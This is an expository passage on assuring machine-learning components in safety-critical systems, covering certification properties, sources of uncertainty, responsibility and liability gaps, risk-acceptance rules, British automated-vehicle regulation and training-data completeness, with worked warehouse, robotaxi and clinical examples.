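A group of French engineers and researchers started instead by asking what properties a learned system would need to be certified. The group belonged to DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning, and included people from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the railway company SNCF. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes how the group arrived at its answer.

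The group first tried to trace faults as safety engineers usually do, by listing what could go wrong at each stage of a model's development. For example, an engineer might set all of a neural network's initial weights to zero, in which case the units in a layer receive identical adjustments and never learn to do different things. The next step would have been to work out how such a mistake could affect the safety of an aircraft or a train. The group found this "intractable in practice", because the training process is too opaque and complex to trace a fault through to its effect.

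The engineers therefore settled for intermediate properties. They could discuss how a bad choice of initial weights would affect the model's robustness, even though they could not show how it might cause an accident. They agreed on eight properties: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability.

The group also examined whether the methods regulators had used to approve several technologies that have something in common with machine learning would work for machine learning itself.

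The closest match was the Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates quantities such as an aircraft's position by combining a prediction with noisy measurements. Like a learned model, it makes statistical estimates, depends heavily on empirical data, and estimates the quality of its results. For both, checking that the code is correct is not enough. For aircraft positioning, engineers address this with a dedicated standard that prescribes the type and number of tests. But a Kalman filter has few inputs, such as position and velocity, and contains a physical model of how the aircraft moves. Engineers also have good statistical knowledge of its surroundings, including satellite errors and the effects of the upper atmosphere. No equivalent knowledge exists for everything a camera might see. Even if it did, following the precedent would mean writing a separate standard for every learned function.

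The second comparison was with estimates of how long a program can take to run. Modern processors are so complex that engineers sometimes estimate the longest possible time statistically, from measurements. But they support these estimates by analysing the hardware and software, which they can inspect in a way that they cannot inspect a trained network.

Commercial processors looked more promising because aircraft manufacturers already use them without fully understanding what is inside. Their confidence comes from experience, since the same chip may run for years in phones, household appliances and critical equipment while users find new errors less and less often. A processor also has a precisely defined set of instructions, so experience with one program is relevant to another, and every test of the software also tests the chip. A network trained to find runways has no such history. It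 does one job in a small number of aircraft, and the conditions it meets vary much more than a processor's instructions do.

The group then worked in the opposite direction, starting with learning methods that already have a useful property and asking what they could be used for. A decision tree, for example, is explainable because it reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, which an engineer can read from top to bottom and even turn into detailed software requirements. But Delseny and colleagues note that decision trees can be unstable and cope badly with missing data, and developers rarely want methods of this kind for images.

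The group drew up seven main challenges from this work. Six are properties from the original list, and the seventh, probabilistic assessment, is about calculating risk.

| Challenge | What developers have to achieve | Where it mainly arises |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic assessment | Relate the model's errors to numerical safety targets | Safety assessment |
| Resilience | Keep the system operating after a fault or error | System architecture |
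| Specifiability | Describe the intended function correctly and completely in requirements | Specification of the component |
| Data quality and representativeness | Obtain data that are free of defects and reflect the intended use | Data selection |
| Explainability | Make the model's behaviour understandable to people | Training |
| Robustness | Handle abnormal or unknown inputs, and treat similar inputs alike | Training |
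| Verifiability | Check whether the component meets its requirements | Verification of the component |

The right-hand column shows that properties and stages are not fully separate. Delseny and colleagues assigned each challenge to one step of development, but warned that this was a simplification and that explainability and verifiability in particular could concern several steps.

The four-stage survey has no real counterpart to probabilistic assessment. Regulations for large passenger aircraft require that the loss of a function such as flight control happens no more than once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. A network that examines ten images a second and is wrong about one in 10,000 will make an average of 3.6 errors an hour. Many of these errors will be harmless, and errors tend to cluster in successive images, but the error rate is more than nine orders of magnitude above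 the permitted rate of loss.

Delseny and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- The model's uncertainty is much higher than the acceptable risk. Better software engineering of the model cannot make up the difference, so the system needs an independent safeguard that filters out the model's errors.
- The two are of the same order of magnitude. The developers have to control both the errors of the model and ordinary engineering faults, and show that the combination is acceptable.
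- The model's uncertainty is much lower than the acceptable risk. Engineering faults then dominate, and the existing standards are sufficient.

This helps a safety-case author early on. The network in the example clearly falls into the first group, so the author knows that the argument must rest mainly on the safeguard, and that another month spent improving the training code will not change this.

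The properties also supply claims that a case can state and support, such as "the detector is robust to changes in lighting", whereas knowing that the team completed the model learning stage reveals little about safety. According to the white paper, developers may be able to do less at the intermediate steps if they can prove the most important requirements mathematically at the end, but they need to do more if the final checks are weak. A model might even remain a black box if the safety assessment doesn't require an explanation of its behaviour.

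But a set of good properties may not add up to a safe system. The group regarded its original eight as "necessary (but not sufficient)", and it acknowledged that it is difficult to prove that any such set covers everything certification is meant to achieve. For example, the designers of a warehouse vehicle might believe it can stop within 50 cm when it needs 90 cm with a full load. The vehicle would still hit people even if its person detector were robust, explainable and fully verified. The white paper concentrates on learned components and deals with the whole system mainly under resilience, so someone who followed the list might not look for this mistake.

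The FAA has tried to avoid the problem of completeness with a much shorter list. Its "overarching properties" are that the intended functions are right, that the implementation performs them correctly, and that anything extra in it has no unacceptable effect on safety. Together these come close to a definition of a safe product. Delseny and colleagues point out that they are too abstract to apply until someone refines them, which again raises the question of whether the refined list is complete.

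Properties can also conflict. According to Ashmore and colleagues, keeping a model simple enough for people to understand often makes it less accurate. The list of seven does not indicate whether a slightly less accurate detector that engineers can explain would be safer than a more accurate one that they can't. That depends on who would use the explanation and whether they could act on it in time.

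### Three sources of uncertainty

Neither stages nor properties explain why an argument that looks complete might still be wrong. A third group of researchers begins there.

The idea predates the current interest in machine learning. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) deals with safety-related software in general and separates two kinds of uncertainty. Essential uncertainty comes from limited understanding of the physical system and its surroundings, such as not knowing how volcanic ash affects the range of a radar. Accidental uncertainty comes from the limitations of development methods and tools, and is the only kind that better tools reduce.

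Burton and Herd developed a version for autonomous systems, in which uncertainty arises in three places. The environment is too complex and unpredictable to model completely. The system observes the environment through imperfect sensors. It then interprets these observations and decides what to do, using models that may be wrong. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* traces the scheme to Lovell's work on decision-making, in which the three are nested layers, with a decision at the centre, the evidence available for it around that, and the world outside.

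All three sources of uncertainty can contribute to the same accident. In the warehouse, the designers may not know that workers kneel to read the labels on low shelves, which is uncertainty about the environment. The camera may be mounted so high that a kneeling person appears as a small, rounded shape, which is a problem of observation. And the network may have learned to rely on visible legs, which is a weakness in the system's own model.

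The result is what Burton and Herd call assurance uncertainty. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on automated driving, describes this as uncertainty about the confidence that a claim is or will be satisfied. It affects the people who judge the vehicle, whereas the other three affect the vehicle itself. A detector might recognise every kneeling worker it encounters, but if nobody has tested this, the assessor has no good reason to believe it.

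The same paper links the main assurance challenges of automated driving to operation in an open world, where designers cannot list everything that might happen. Much of the difficulty therefore has little to do with machine learning itself. Even if programmers could write a person detector by hand, they would not know every posture a worker might adopt. This point is useful because the other framings can give the impression that better training would solve most of the problem.

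Separating the sources of uncertainty helps an author choose a remedy. Uncertainty about the environment can call for a narrower operational design domain, such as one that keeps the vehicle out of aisles where people work on low shelves. A second sensor of a different type addresses uncertainty in observation. Options for addressing uncertainty in the model include more varied training data and an independent monitor. Retraining the network may achieve very little if the problem is the position of the camera.

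Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti use the sources of uncertainty to look for gaps in current practice under each of the 4+1 principles of software safety. The following table uses material from the earlier surveys to make a similar comparison. The first four gaps come from Ashmore and colleagues and the last from Delseny and colleagues.

| Principle | What practice lacked |
|---|---|
| Requirements address hazards | A way to measure whether the data, which act as detailed requirements, cover the conditions of use |
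| The intent of requirements stays intact | A traceable breakdown of requirements, and a general way to connect them to features of the model |
| The software satisfies its requirements | Grounds for saying how much test coverage is enough |
| Engineers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour | Broad knowledge of the typical errors of learned models and how to detect and correct them |
| Confidence matches risk | An established method for combining a model's statistical errors with a system's safety targets |

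The sources of uncertainty explain why these gaps persist. In an open environment the list of hazards is never complete, so the first gap would remain even with a perfect model. The second exists because nobody can read requirements in a network's weights, and collecting more images does not change that. The table describes the field in 2019 and 2021, and later methods have reduced some of the gaps.

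Knowing the source of uncertainty doesn't tell engineers how much of it is acceptable. If two vehicles use the same detector in the same building, engineers may be equally unsure how well it recognises kneeling people. But if one is a light trolley with a soft bumper that moves at a slow walking pace, and the other is a forklift carrying two tonnes, the forklift poses a greater risk. *What's Really Different with AI?* cites a standard definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Under this definition, the significance of a given amount of uncertainty depends on what is at stake. Judging whether that uncertainty is acceptable therefore requires a hazard analysis and a decision about acceptable risk.

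Dividing the problem by source of uncertainty can also lead to endless qualification, because the writer of a safety case can always think of another source of doubt. A long list of doubts can make a careful safety case look weaker than a careless one. The framing needs a rule for when to stop looking, and a division into environment, observation and system does not provide one.

### Describing the system before assuring it

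All of these methods require some judgement about how difficult a particular system will be to assure. People often express this as a single level of autonomy, as in the car industry's levels of driving automation. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) argues that one number leaves out too much. A system can have a low level of autonomy, and so appear low-risk, because a person supervises it. But if it learned its behaviour from data, or operates somewhere that changes quickly, the supervisor will find it harder to keep it safe. The levels also mean different things in different industries. A Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over, but a Level 3 ship under one maritime scheme does not.

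INSYTE replaces the single level with eight dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5:

- System design: how far the system works without explicit instructions (underspecification), and how well it copes with uncertainty and change (adaptiveness).
- Functionality: the range of tasks it performs (breadth), and how complex they are (depth).
- Operating environment: how varied its surroundings are (diversity), and how quickly they change (dynamism).
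- Operational independence: how far it can work without human intervention, and without constant human oversight.

An eight-axis chart displays the scores as a shape, and nearly 1.7 million combinations of scores are possible. Porter and colleagues based the first version on experience from 25 demonstration projects in fields such as healthcare, mining and shipping, and revised it after trials with people from different professions. The University of York offers it as an aid to safety engineering, assurance and communication.

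Both warehouse vehicles might drive all day without anyone intervening, so a scale based only on independence from an operator could place them at the same level. INSYTE would separate them because the self-guided vehicle scores higher on underspecification and on both environmental dimensions. The older vehicle follows programmed rules along a fixed path, so it scores 0 for underspecification and low on the other two.

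These scores also relate to the sources of uncertainty. Diversity and dynamism describe the environment, and underspecification indicates how much of the system's behaviour its designers left to learning. No dimension covers observation, although Porter and colleagues include sensor noise and faults among the things an adaptive system has to handle. Two robots with the same chart could therefore have very different cameras, and an author would need to describe the sensors separately.

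Some of the levels are hard to apply. A system is at Level 1 for underspecification if engineers have encoded most of its requirements as rules, typically more than two thirds, and at Level 2 if they have encoded a smaller share, typically less than one third. A system with half its requirements in rules fits neither description well. Level 3 covers systems that learned most of their requirements from labelled data, which can also be true at Level 2. There is also no obvious way to count the requirements that a network has learned from a million images. This may not matter much for a rough comparison between designs, but an author should be wary of letting the required amount of evidence depend on a difference of one level.

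The scores describe what a system can do and where it operates but don't measure harm, so a robot that sorts parcels could have the same chart as one that handles molten metal. Porter and colleagues also treat all eight dimensions equally and leave users to set their own priorities. In a safety case, those priorities have to follow from the hazards. If the main danger is a forklift striking someone, how quickly people enter its path is likely to matter far more than how many tasks it can perform.

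## Why can the intended behaviour not be fully specified?

Even with a perfect camera and detector, the designers of the self-guided warehouse vehicle could not fully specify what it should do. Suppose two workers are talking in an aisle. The vehicle could wait, sound a horn, edge past or take a longer route. A human driver would choose by judging how absorbed the workers are and how urgent the load is. The designers know roughly what they want, but they can't list every such case and the right response to each.

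The result is a semantic gap between intended and specified behaviour. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) traces this gap to three root causes. It argues that the same causes also produce a responsibility gap, where nobody deserves moral blame for a harm, and a liability gap, where the victim has nobody to claim compensation from.

### Three root causes

- An open environment. City streets contain too many kinds of people, vehicles and events to list at design time. They also keep changing, partly because people adapt to the automated vehicles around them.
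- A complex system. Many sensors and algorithms interact, some of them may change through learning, and the system's model of its surroundings is always incomplete.
- The transfer of decisions from people to the machine. Drivers and doctors supply interpretation, ethical judgement and knowledge of the law without anyone having to write it down. When a machine takes over, the designers have to specify it.

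Researchers who divide the problem by source of uncertainty also include the open environment and the complex system, but not the transfer of decisions from people to the system. This transfer explains why automating an old function can make it harder to specify. For example, the designers of an ordinary car never had to state when it may cross a solid white line, because the driver decided.

Burton and colleagues accept that every complex system has some semantic gap. The A320's test for being "on the ground" had one. Engineers usually narrow such gaps by reviewing requirements and testing in the field, but these methods help less when the environment is open and no person is there to handle what the designers forgot.

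### A car in the city and an adviser on the ward

One of the paper's two cases is a car with Level 4 automation, which drives itself in a city with no human driver to take over. Its specification has to cover every situation, including those with no completely safe option. Suppose something blocks the car's lane, and a solid line separates that lane from the next. Crossing the line breaks the law, but if the car stops, another vehicle could hit it from behind, and other drivers would expect it to go round. A rule would have to specify which obstacles justify crossing, how much clear road the car needs and how long it should wait first.

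Writers on automated cars often discuss the trolley problem, in which a driver must choose between killing five people and killing one. Burton and colleagues consider it a poor guide to design. Engineers try to avoid such dilemmas by making the car drive cautiously, and they try to reduce the force of any unavoidable impact. Real decisions also depend on small differences between situations, which the trolley problem deliberately removes.

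The other case is the AI Clinician, which advises intensive-care doctors on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 20% of these patients die within 90 days. Treatment includes intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and doctors disagree about the best balance between them. For each four-hour window, the system uses 48 variables to place the patient in one of 750 states, then recommends one of five levels for each treatment.

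The doctors intend to cure the patient, but the system is specified to choose actions that will probably move the patient into a higher-scoring state. The model is memoryless and uses only the present state, so it gives the same advice for a patient who has improved all day and one who has worsened all day if their current readings are similar enough. The electronic record also omits some of what a doctor can observe, so the system may recommend more fluid for someone who is visibly waterlogged.

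The AI Clinician takes over only part of the decision, because a doctor makes the final choice. But a doctor who forms an independent opinion every time gains little from the system, and a busy doctor who accepts its advice without question in effect lets it make the whole decision.

### Learning moves the difficulty

Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning does not remove the difficulty posed by the semantic gap. Designers can provide examples instead of a full specification, but they then have to show that the learned behaviour matches what they intended.

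The intended behaviour is difficult to specify fully, partly because learned models output probabilities that can change abruptly. In one video frame, a model might assign an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human viewer, it might assign 26% to a pedestrian and 67% to a road sign.

The AI Clinician shows how the lack of a specification affects testing. Testing it directly would mean following its advice and comparing the results with standard care. But bad advice could seriously harm patients, and doctors may be unwilling to follow a recommendation they consider unwise. The developers instead estimated how good the recommendations were by comparing them with decisions doctors had made. This required representing the doctors, like the system, as memoryless decision-makers. The test therefore shared one of the system's main simplifications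 and was unlikely to reveal any harm that simplification caused.

Burton and colleagues argue from examples like these and don't measure how much of the difficulty moves. Learning can still be worthwhile, because people often recognise a bad decision more easily than they can write a rule against it. But someone has to decide what counts as a good decision in each test. If the designers don't know whether the car should cross the solid line, they can't tell from a test whether it was right to cross it.

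### How "do not hit pedestrians" becomes a number

Intent can be lost even when every step in a specification is reasonable. The table follows one requirement from a car's designers to the team that trains its pedestrian detector. The numbers are illustrative.

| Level | Requirement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Do not hit pedestrians. | |
| Vehicle | Within its permitted area, the car avoids every collision with a pedestrian that braking can prevent. | Steering around someone, and injuries without contact, such as when a pedestrian falls while jumping clear |
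| Braking | At 50 km/h, the car starts to brake when a pedestrian in its lane is 25 metres away. | A child between parked cars who is about to run out |
| Perception | The detector recognises pedestrians at 25 metres or more. | What counts as a pedestrian, such as someone lying in the road |
| Model | The detector finds 99.5% of the labelled pedestrians in the test images. | Which people it misses, and for how long |

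The designers got 25 metres by adding a margin to the car's stopping distance. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres during a half-second delay and needs about 14 more to stop if it slows by 7 metres per second every second, which makes 21 metres.

The 99.5% figure doesn't show whether the misses are spread across everyone or concentrated on one person. Suppose the test follows 200 people, each for the same number of images. One detector misses each person in one image out of 200. If the camera takes ten images a second, each lapse lasts a tenth of a second, and the car can usually compensate. Another detector finds 199 of the people in every image but never finds the remaining person. Both detectors score 99.5%, but a car using the second could hit that person without braking.

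A similar loss of intent occurred in 2018, when an automated Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Ryan, Porter and colleagues in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, and each change erased the information about the pedestrian's path, so the car could not predict the collision correctly. A score based on single images would count the wrong labels but not the loss of path information.

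### What the remedies cost

Developers can reduce the semantic gap by requiring the system to do less. Burton and colleagues describe a remedy for each root cause in both of their cases, and each remedy has a drawback.

| Root cause | City car | Clinical adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Open environment | Drive only in districts with detailed maps and test data. Price: fewer useful journeys. | Use fewer kinds of information than a doctor would. Price: advice that ignores visible symptoms. |
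| Complex system | Confine learned components to narrow tasks with limited effect on safety, and back them up with parallel sensors and plausibility checks. Price: many more parts and a higher cost. | Represent treatment as a series of memoryless choices, which are easier to explain. Price: a poor picture of how doctors decide. |
| Transfer of decisions | Keep a supervising driver, or stop at the roadside when the situation is unclear. Price: less automation. | Leave the final decision to the doctor. Price: doctors may rely on the advice too much. |

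The remedies for the open environment differ more than they appear to in the table. Keeping a car in one district prevents it from encountering situations that arise only elsewhere. But giving the clinical system fewer inputs leaves the ward as complex as before, because the patient's history still matters even when the model doesn't have it.

Keeping a person in charge works only if that person is ready to act. The car in Tempe had limited ability to brake on its own and relied on a safety driver, who was distracted and reacted too late. Uber had underestimated how much people's attention drops once they trust a system.

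Developers can relax these limits as they gather evidence. They can also start with easier tasks. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) points out that a function that reads traffic signs and warns the driver about speed leaves much less uncertainty than one that recognises pedestrians for a self-driving car. The paper suggests that regulators could require an assessment of this difficulty before approving a system, although researchers have not yet agreed on criteria for the assessment.

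### Who answers for the harm?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machine actions that nobody controls well enough to take responsibility for. Burton and colleagues explain this gap using two conditions for moral responsibility that go back to Aristotle. The control condition is that the action must reflect the person's intentions. The epistemic condition is that the person must have understood the action and its likely consequences, although ignorance caused by negligence does not excuse them.

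Because of the semantic gap, a manufacturer that could not fully specify what it intended has less control over what the car does and can't foresee how it will behave in every street. The manufacturer, the operator and the user may all contribute to an injury without any of them deserving the blame.

*The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) describes another problem, which affects the approval of a whole type of product. A regulator who has examined the first aircraft of a type can normally expect the thousandth to behave the same way. If each copy keeps learning after delivery, the regulator can no longer expect this, and engineers may be unable to tell a design error from a learning error. This part of the responsibility gap largely closes if training ends before deployment, as it does under the draft aviation standard.

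To narrow the part of the gap that arises in design, Burton and colleagues propose reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. A group of engineers, lawyers and others with relevant experience, none of whom would gain personally from the result, considers difficult cases from simulations. They might judge that the car should cross the solid line to pass a fallen branch. They compare this judgement with their principles, such as obeying the law, and with what the car can do. Then they revise the judgement, the principles or the limits on the car until everything is consistent. The agreed cases become a reference for how the car should behave.

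This would give the manufacturer a better claim to have understood and intended the car's behaviour, but the developers would still have to demonstrate that the trained model behaves as the group agreed. Burton and colleagues also note that the method doesn't deal with events after the design phase, needs time limits, and should ideally have a regulator overseeing it.

Ryan and colleagues are concerned more with who is answerable than with who is to blame. Someone is answerable if others can fairly ask them to justify what they did, and if their justification is good, they may deserve no blame. Ryan and colleagues draw a diagram that links people and organisations to their tasks, then mark how each task could fail, using words such as "late" or "insufficient". The diagram can go into the safety case.

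For the Tempe crash, the diagram shows that the safety driver did not monitor the road sufficiently. It also shows an insufficient risk assessment by Uber and a failure to check that the driver was paying attention. Prosecutors found Uber not criminally liable, and the company settled the civil claim out of court. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Ryan and colleagues call an operator who absorbs the blame for a system's failures a "liability sink", and they show how other people's omissions had put more of the burden on this driver.

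They also tried the method on a diabetes tool still in development, which predicts complications from patients' records. Records from patients in deprived areas were much scarcer and had more missing values. Clinic staff had kept the records to treat patients, so nobody was responsible for making them suitable for training a model. The diagram exposed this gap, and the researchers made the developer responsible for compensating for the bias. They have not yet tried the diagrams in a real safety case, so it is unclear how well this works in practice.

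### Who pays for the harm?

A company can be legally liable for an accident without being morally responsible for it. English law usually protects people from the negligence of employees in this way, through vicarious liability. If a delivery rider carelessly knocks someone down at work, the victim can claim from the employer without showing that the employer did anything wrong.

Now suppose the company replaces its riders with delivery robots. A robot is not a legal person, so it can't be negligent in law, and the company can't be vicariously liable for its actions. Burton and colleagues call this a liability gap. The victim could still sue the company for choosing or maintaining the robot badly, but a company that followed the manufacturer's instructions would rarely be at fault.

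A claim against the manufacturer doesn't fill the gap either. In 2019, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 required the victim to prove that the product was defective, though not that the manufacturer was at fault. The manufacturer had a defence if the defect arose after the sale, or if the scientific knowledge of the time would not have revealed it. The Act was also unlikely to cover software supplied over the internet.

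The liability gap gives companies a reason to automate that has nothing to do with safety. Suppose riders and robots each injure one person in every 100,000 deliveries, the riders are always at fault, and each injury costs £20,000. The company pays an average of 20 pence per delivery in compensation if it uses riders, and little or nothing if it uses robots, in which case the injured people bear the rest of the cost.

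Burton and colleagues want the law to be "tech neutral", so that it neither encourages nor discourages a new technology that is exactly as risky as the old one. They propose a statute that would treat the machine as if it were a person solely to make its user liable for the harm it does, without giving the machine any rights. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 had already made car insurers liable to victims, but no equivalent law covered other autonomous systems.

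### Three rules for accepting risk

Compensation comes after an injury. Before deployment, someone has to decide how much risk to accept, and engineers have several rules for this.

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable" and comes from British safety law. Under ALARP, the risk must be tolerable, and the developer must reduce it further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. GAMAB is a French principle under which a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. A positive risk balance requires automated driving to cause less harm than human driving. In 2017, a German ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated vehicles.

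Suppose crashes involving a city's taxis kill ten people a year, eight in vehicles and two pedestrians. An automated fleet would reduce the deaths to seven, but with three in vehicles and four pedestrians. For £1 million a year, the operator could add a sensor that would save two of the pedestrians.

| Rule | Result without the extra sensor |
|---|---|
| ALARP | The fleet fails, unless £500,000 is a grossly disproportionate price for preventing a death. |
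| GAMAB | The fleet passes, with seven deaths instead of ten. |
| Positive risk balance | The fleet passes, for the same reason. |

ALARP is the most demanding rule in this example because it requires the operator to consider what else they could do to reduce risk. But it is hard to apply to a learned component. Engineers may not know how much risk another 10,000 training images would remove, and Ryan and colleagues note that there is little agreement on what counts as good practice in machine learning.

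The two comparative rules need a fair baseline. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, give the example of a new automated car that drives on empty streets in good weather. The average human-driven car is 12 years old and travels in snow and on dangerous roads, sometimes with a drunk driver. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five. A new car could even seem safer than the average car because of its automatic emergency brakes, while its automated driver made it more dangerous than the same car with a human driver.

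Deaths are also too rare to settle the question early. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would cause about 0.04 deaths on average in three million miles, so a record of no deaths over that distance is almost no evidence that it is safe. Data on injuries accumulate faster. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK government consultation paper, cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. The research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. This is strong evidence of a benefit for one operator, but it doesn't show how another company's cars would perform on British roads.

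Burton and McDermid would combine a baseline of this kind with several risk indicators and keep checking them after deployment. They describe a proposal for a regulator to compare accident rates with a target. The regulator would turn to a manufacturer if only that manufacturer's cars had a problem. If every make had the same problem, the specification might be at fault, and the regulator would consider changing the rules.

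### Who bears the risk?

All three rules can allow pedestrian deaths in the taxi example to rise from two to four. ALARP requires the extra sensor because it is good value, not because pedestrians are worse off. If the sensor cost £100 million a year, ALARP might not require it.

Koopman and Widen therefore regard a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. They cite researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but the public may not accept it. They would also require that vulnerable groups face no added risk and that the computer does not drive negligently. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the robotaxi company Cruise had to shut down operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, even though Cruise had claimed a large positive risk balance based on its data.

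A safety case can explicitly address how risk is distributed. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a template whose main claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable. Here that means nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The template covers benefits, harms, people's control over their own lives, and whether all three are distributed fairly. Transparency supports the whole argument.

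An imaginary robotaxi service illustrates the method. The first step is to list the groups affected, including passengers, pedestrians, residents, taxi drivers and the operator. The second is to record the benefits, residual risks and constraints on autonomy for each group. The third is to look for unfair combinations. No group may bear risk without any benefit, and people who bear risk for a very small benefit must receive compensation. If pedestrians gained nothing from the service, for example, the operator would have to change it or not deploy it.

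The next step is to check that the service won't entrench inequalities, for instance by making travel less affordable for residents on low incomes. Finally, representatives of the groups use reflective equilibrium to agree on conditions, such as retraining for taxi drivers.

This would expose the problem in the taxi example, because the pedestrians have their own row in the table. But the result depends on how finely the table divides people into groups. Almost any new service makes somebody worse off, so with enough groups, at least one will have an objection. The word "reasonably" is meant to limit which objections should stop a deployment, but people may disagree about what is reasonable as much as about the original decision. Porter and colleagues also leave open how to measure harms such as anxiety or loss of privacy, and how much of them is tolerable.

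### The British rules for automated vehicles

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the Secretary of State for Transport responsible for deciding whether self-driving vehicles are safe enough to authorise. The minister must publish a statement of safety principles to guide the decision. Official law reformers had earlier consulted the public on three possible safety standards. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer, so the reformers recommended leaving the choice to the minister.

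The government published a draft statement in June 2026 and invited comments until 9 September. The draft requires vehicles to be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a higher standard than that of the average driver, who may be tired or drunk. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had considered this standard too low. The industry body ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

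The draft contains no numerical target. According to *Automated vehicles*, British deployments will be too small in the short to medium term to show whether a fleet has met such a target, and crash figures would arrive too late to help with the first authorisation. Instead, the government relies on ten principles about behaviour, such as responding to hazards proactively and driving predictably.

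These principles also have a semantic gap. The government found no clear definition of careful and competent driving, and the draft calls for "contextually appropriate" action without listing the contexts. It also requires vehicles to obey traffic laws, but that doesn't settle whether a car may cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle. Manufacturers and assessors will have to work out such cases themselves.

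The draft does address how risk is distributed. Vehicles should improve road safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is weaker than a recommendation in a 2020 European Commission report, which Koopman and Widen summarise as allowing no increase in risk for any category of road user. The British wording could permit a small increase for pedestrians if the benefit to others were large enough, and the draft doesn't define "disproportionate".

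A statement about safety doesn't cover some of the wider interests in the robotaxi example. The London Assembly Transport Committee considered these in its October 2026 report, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, which covers who decides whether to permit driverless passenger services. Its criteria for consent include congestion and accessibility as well as road danger, and it deals separately with job losses among taxi and private hire drivers.

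## What must be shown about the data?

Training data stand in for a detailed specification, so a flaw in the data is a flaw in the specification. Delseny and colleagues observe that data essentially determine the behaviour of a learned component, whereas instructions determine that of a conventional program. A detector may therefore never have learned to recognise a kneeling worker, even though a reviewer finds nothing wrong with its code.

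Checking the data directly is hard. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each of a million images would need about 35 working weeks, and might still not notice that a posture was missing.

### Four aims for a data set

In their four-stage division of development, Ashmore and colleagues set four aims for data.

| Aim | What it means | A failure | A method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The data match the intended use. | A car for British roads learns from German road signs. | Plan the collection as an experiment, and justify the choice of conditions. |
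| Complete | The data cover the conditions of use and their combinations. | Each kind of animal appears against its own typical background, so the model may learn the background. | Search for large regions of the input space with no samples. |
| Balanced | Each class and feature has enough samples. | Volunteers aged 20 to 40 supply nearly all the data for a model meant for everyone. | Count the samples, then collect more of the rare ones. |
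| Accurate | Measurements and labels reflect reality. | Some annotators call a person walking astride a bicycle a pedestrian, and others a cyclist. | Document the labelling process and control changes to the files. |

A data set can be balanced but incomplete. For instance, half of the warehouse images might contain a person, but all the images might have been taken during the day shift.

Completeness also depends on which inputs the engineers consider. The operational domain is the set of inputs the model may receive in its intended environment. The failure domain covers inputs that arise when another part of the system breaks, and the adversarial domain covers inputs from an attacker. Ashmore and colleagues count a fly on the camera lens as part of the operational domain and a cracked lens as part of the failure domain. Ordinary filming will eventually capture a fly, but engineers will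 probably have to simulate the crack.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the four aims to a car that has to recognise British traffic signs. The developers start with about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, all from Germany. They delete the signs that British roads don't have, but deleting images can't add the British signs that Germany lacks. For balance, they require equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations. Warnings about particular kinds of wildlife are too rare, so the developers merge them into one class. This balances the set, but the detector no longer has to tell those warnings apart, which is probably harmless for wildlife but would not be for speed limits.

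The completeness requirement is the hardest to meet. The data must include samples of every viable combination of six features, such as rain, glare and damage to the sign. The levels listed for these features give 1,728 combinations. Covering each combination for all 43 classes would take 74,304 images, more than the dataset contains, although some combinations may be impossible.

### How many images are enough?

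An illustrative calculation for the warehouse shows how quickly the numbers grow. Suppose the engineers decide that five lighting conditions, four kinds of weather (the loading bay is open to the air), six postures and four levels of occlusion matter. Occlusion is how much of the person something else hides. The number of combinations is

5 × 4 × 6 × 4 = 480

With 100 images of each, the set has 48,000 images.

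It would be cheaper to leave a camera running and take images at random, but rare combinations would then be rare in the data too. Suppose one image in 100,000 shows a worker lying half hidden in fog at night. A random sample of 48,000 images would contain 0.48 of these on average, and the probability that it contains none is

(1 − 0.00001)^48,000 ≈ e^(−0.48) ≈ 0.62

or about 62%. The engineers would need roughly 300,000 random images for a 95% chance of getting at least one, and ten million to expect 100. An actor and a fog machine could produce 100 in an afternoon.

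But a staged set no longer reflects how often things happen. Suppose a detector fails completely in one of the 480 combinations and works perfectly in the rest. It scores 99.8% on the staged set, whichever combination it is. If the combination makes up one image in 100,000, the detector is right 99.999% of the time in use. If the combination makes up a tenth of the working day, the detector is right only 90% of the time. The engineers therefore have to weight the error rate eᵢ in each combination by the combination's share fᵢ of actual use:

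error rate in use = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + … + f₄₈₀e₄₈₀

Even this treats all errors as equally harmful. The combination with the half-hidden worker adds almost nothing to the sum, but missing that person could be fatal.

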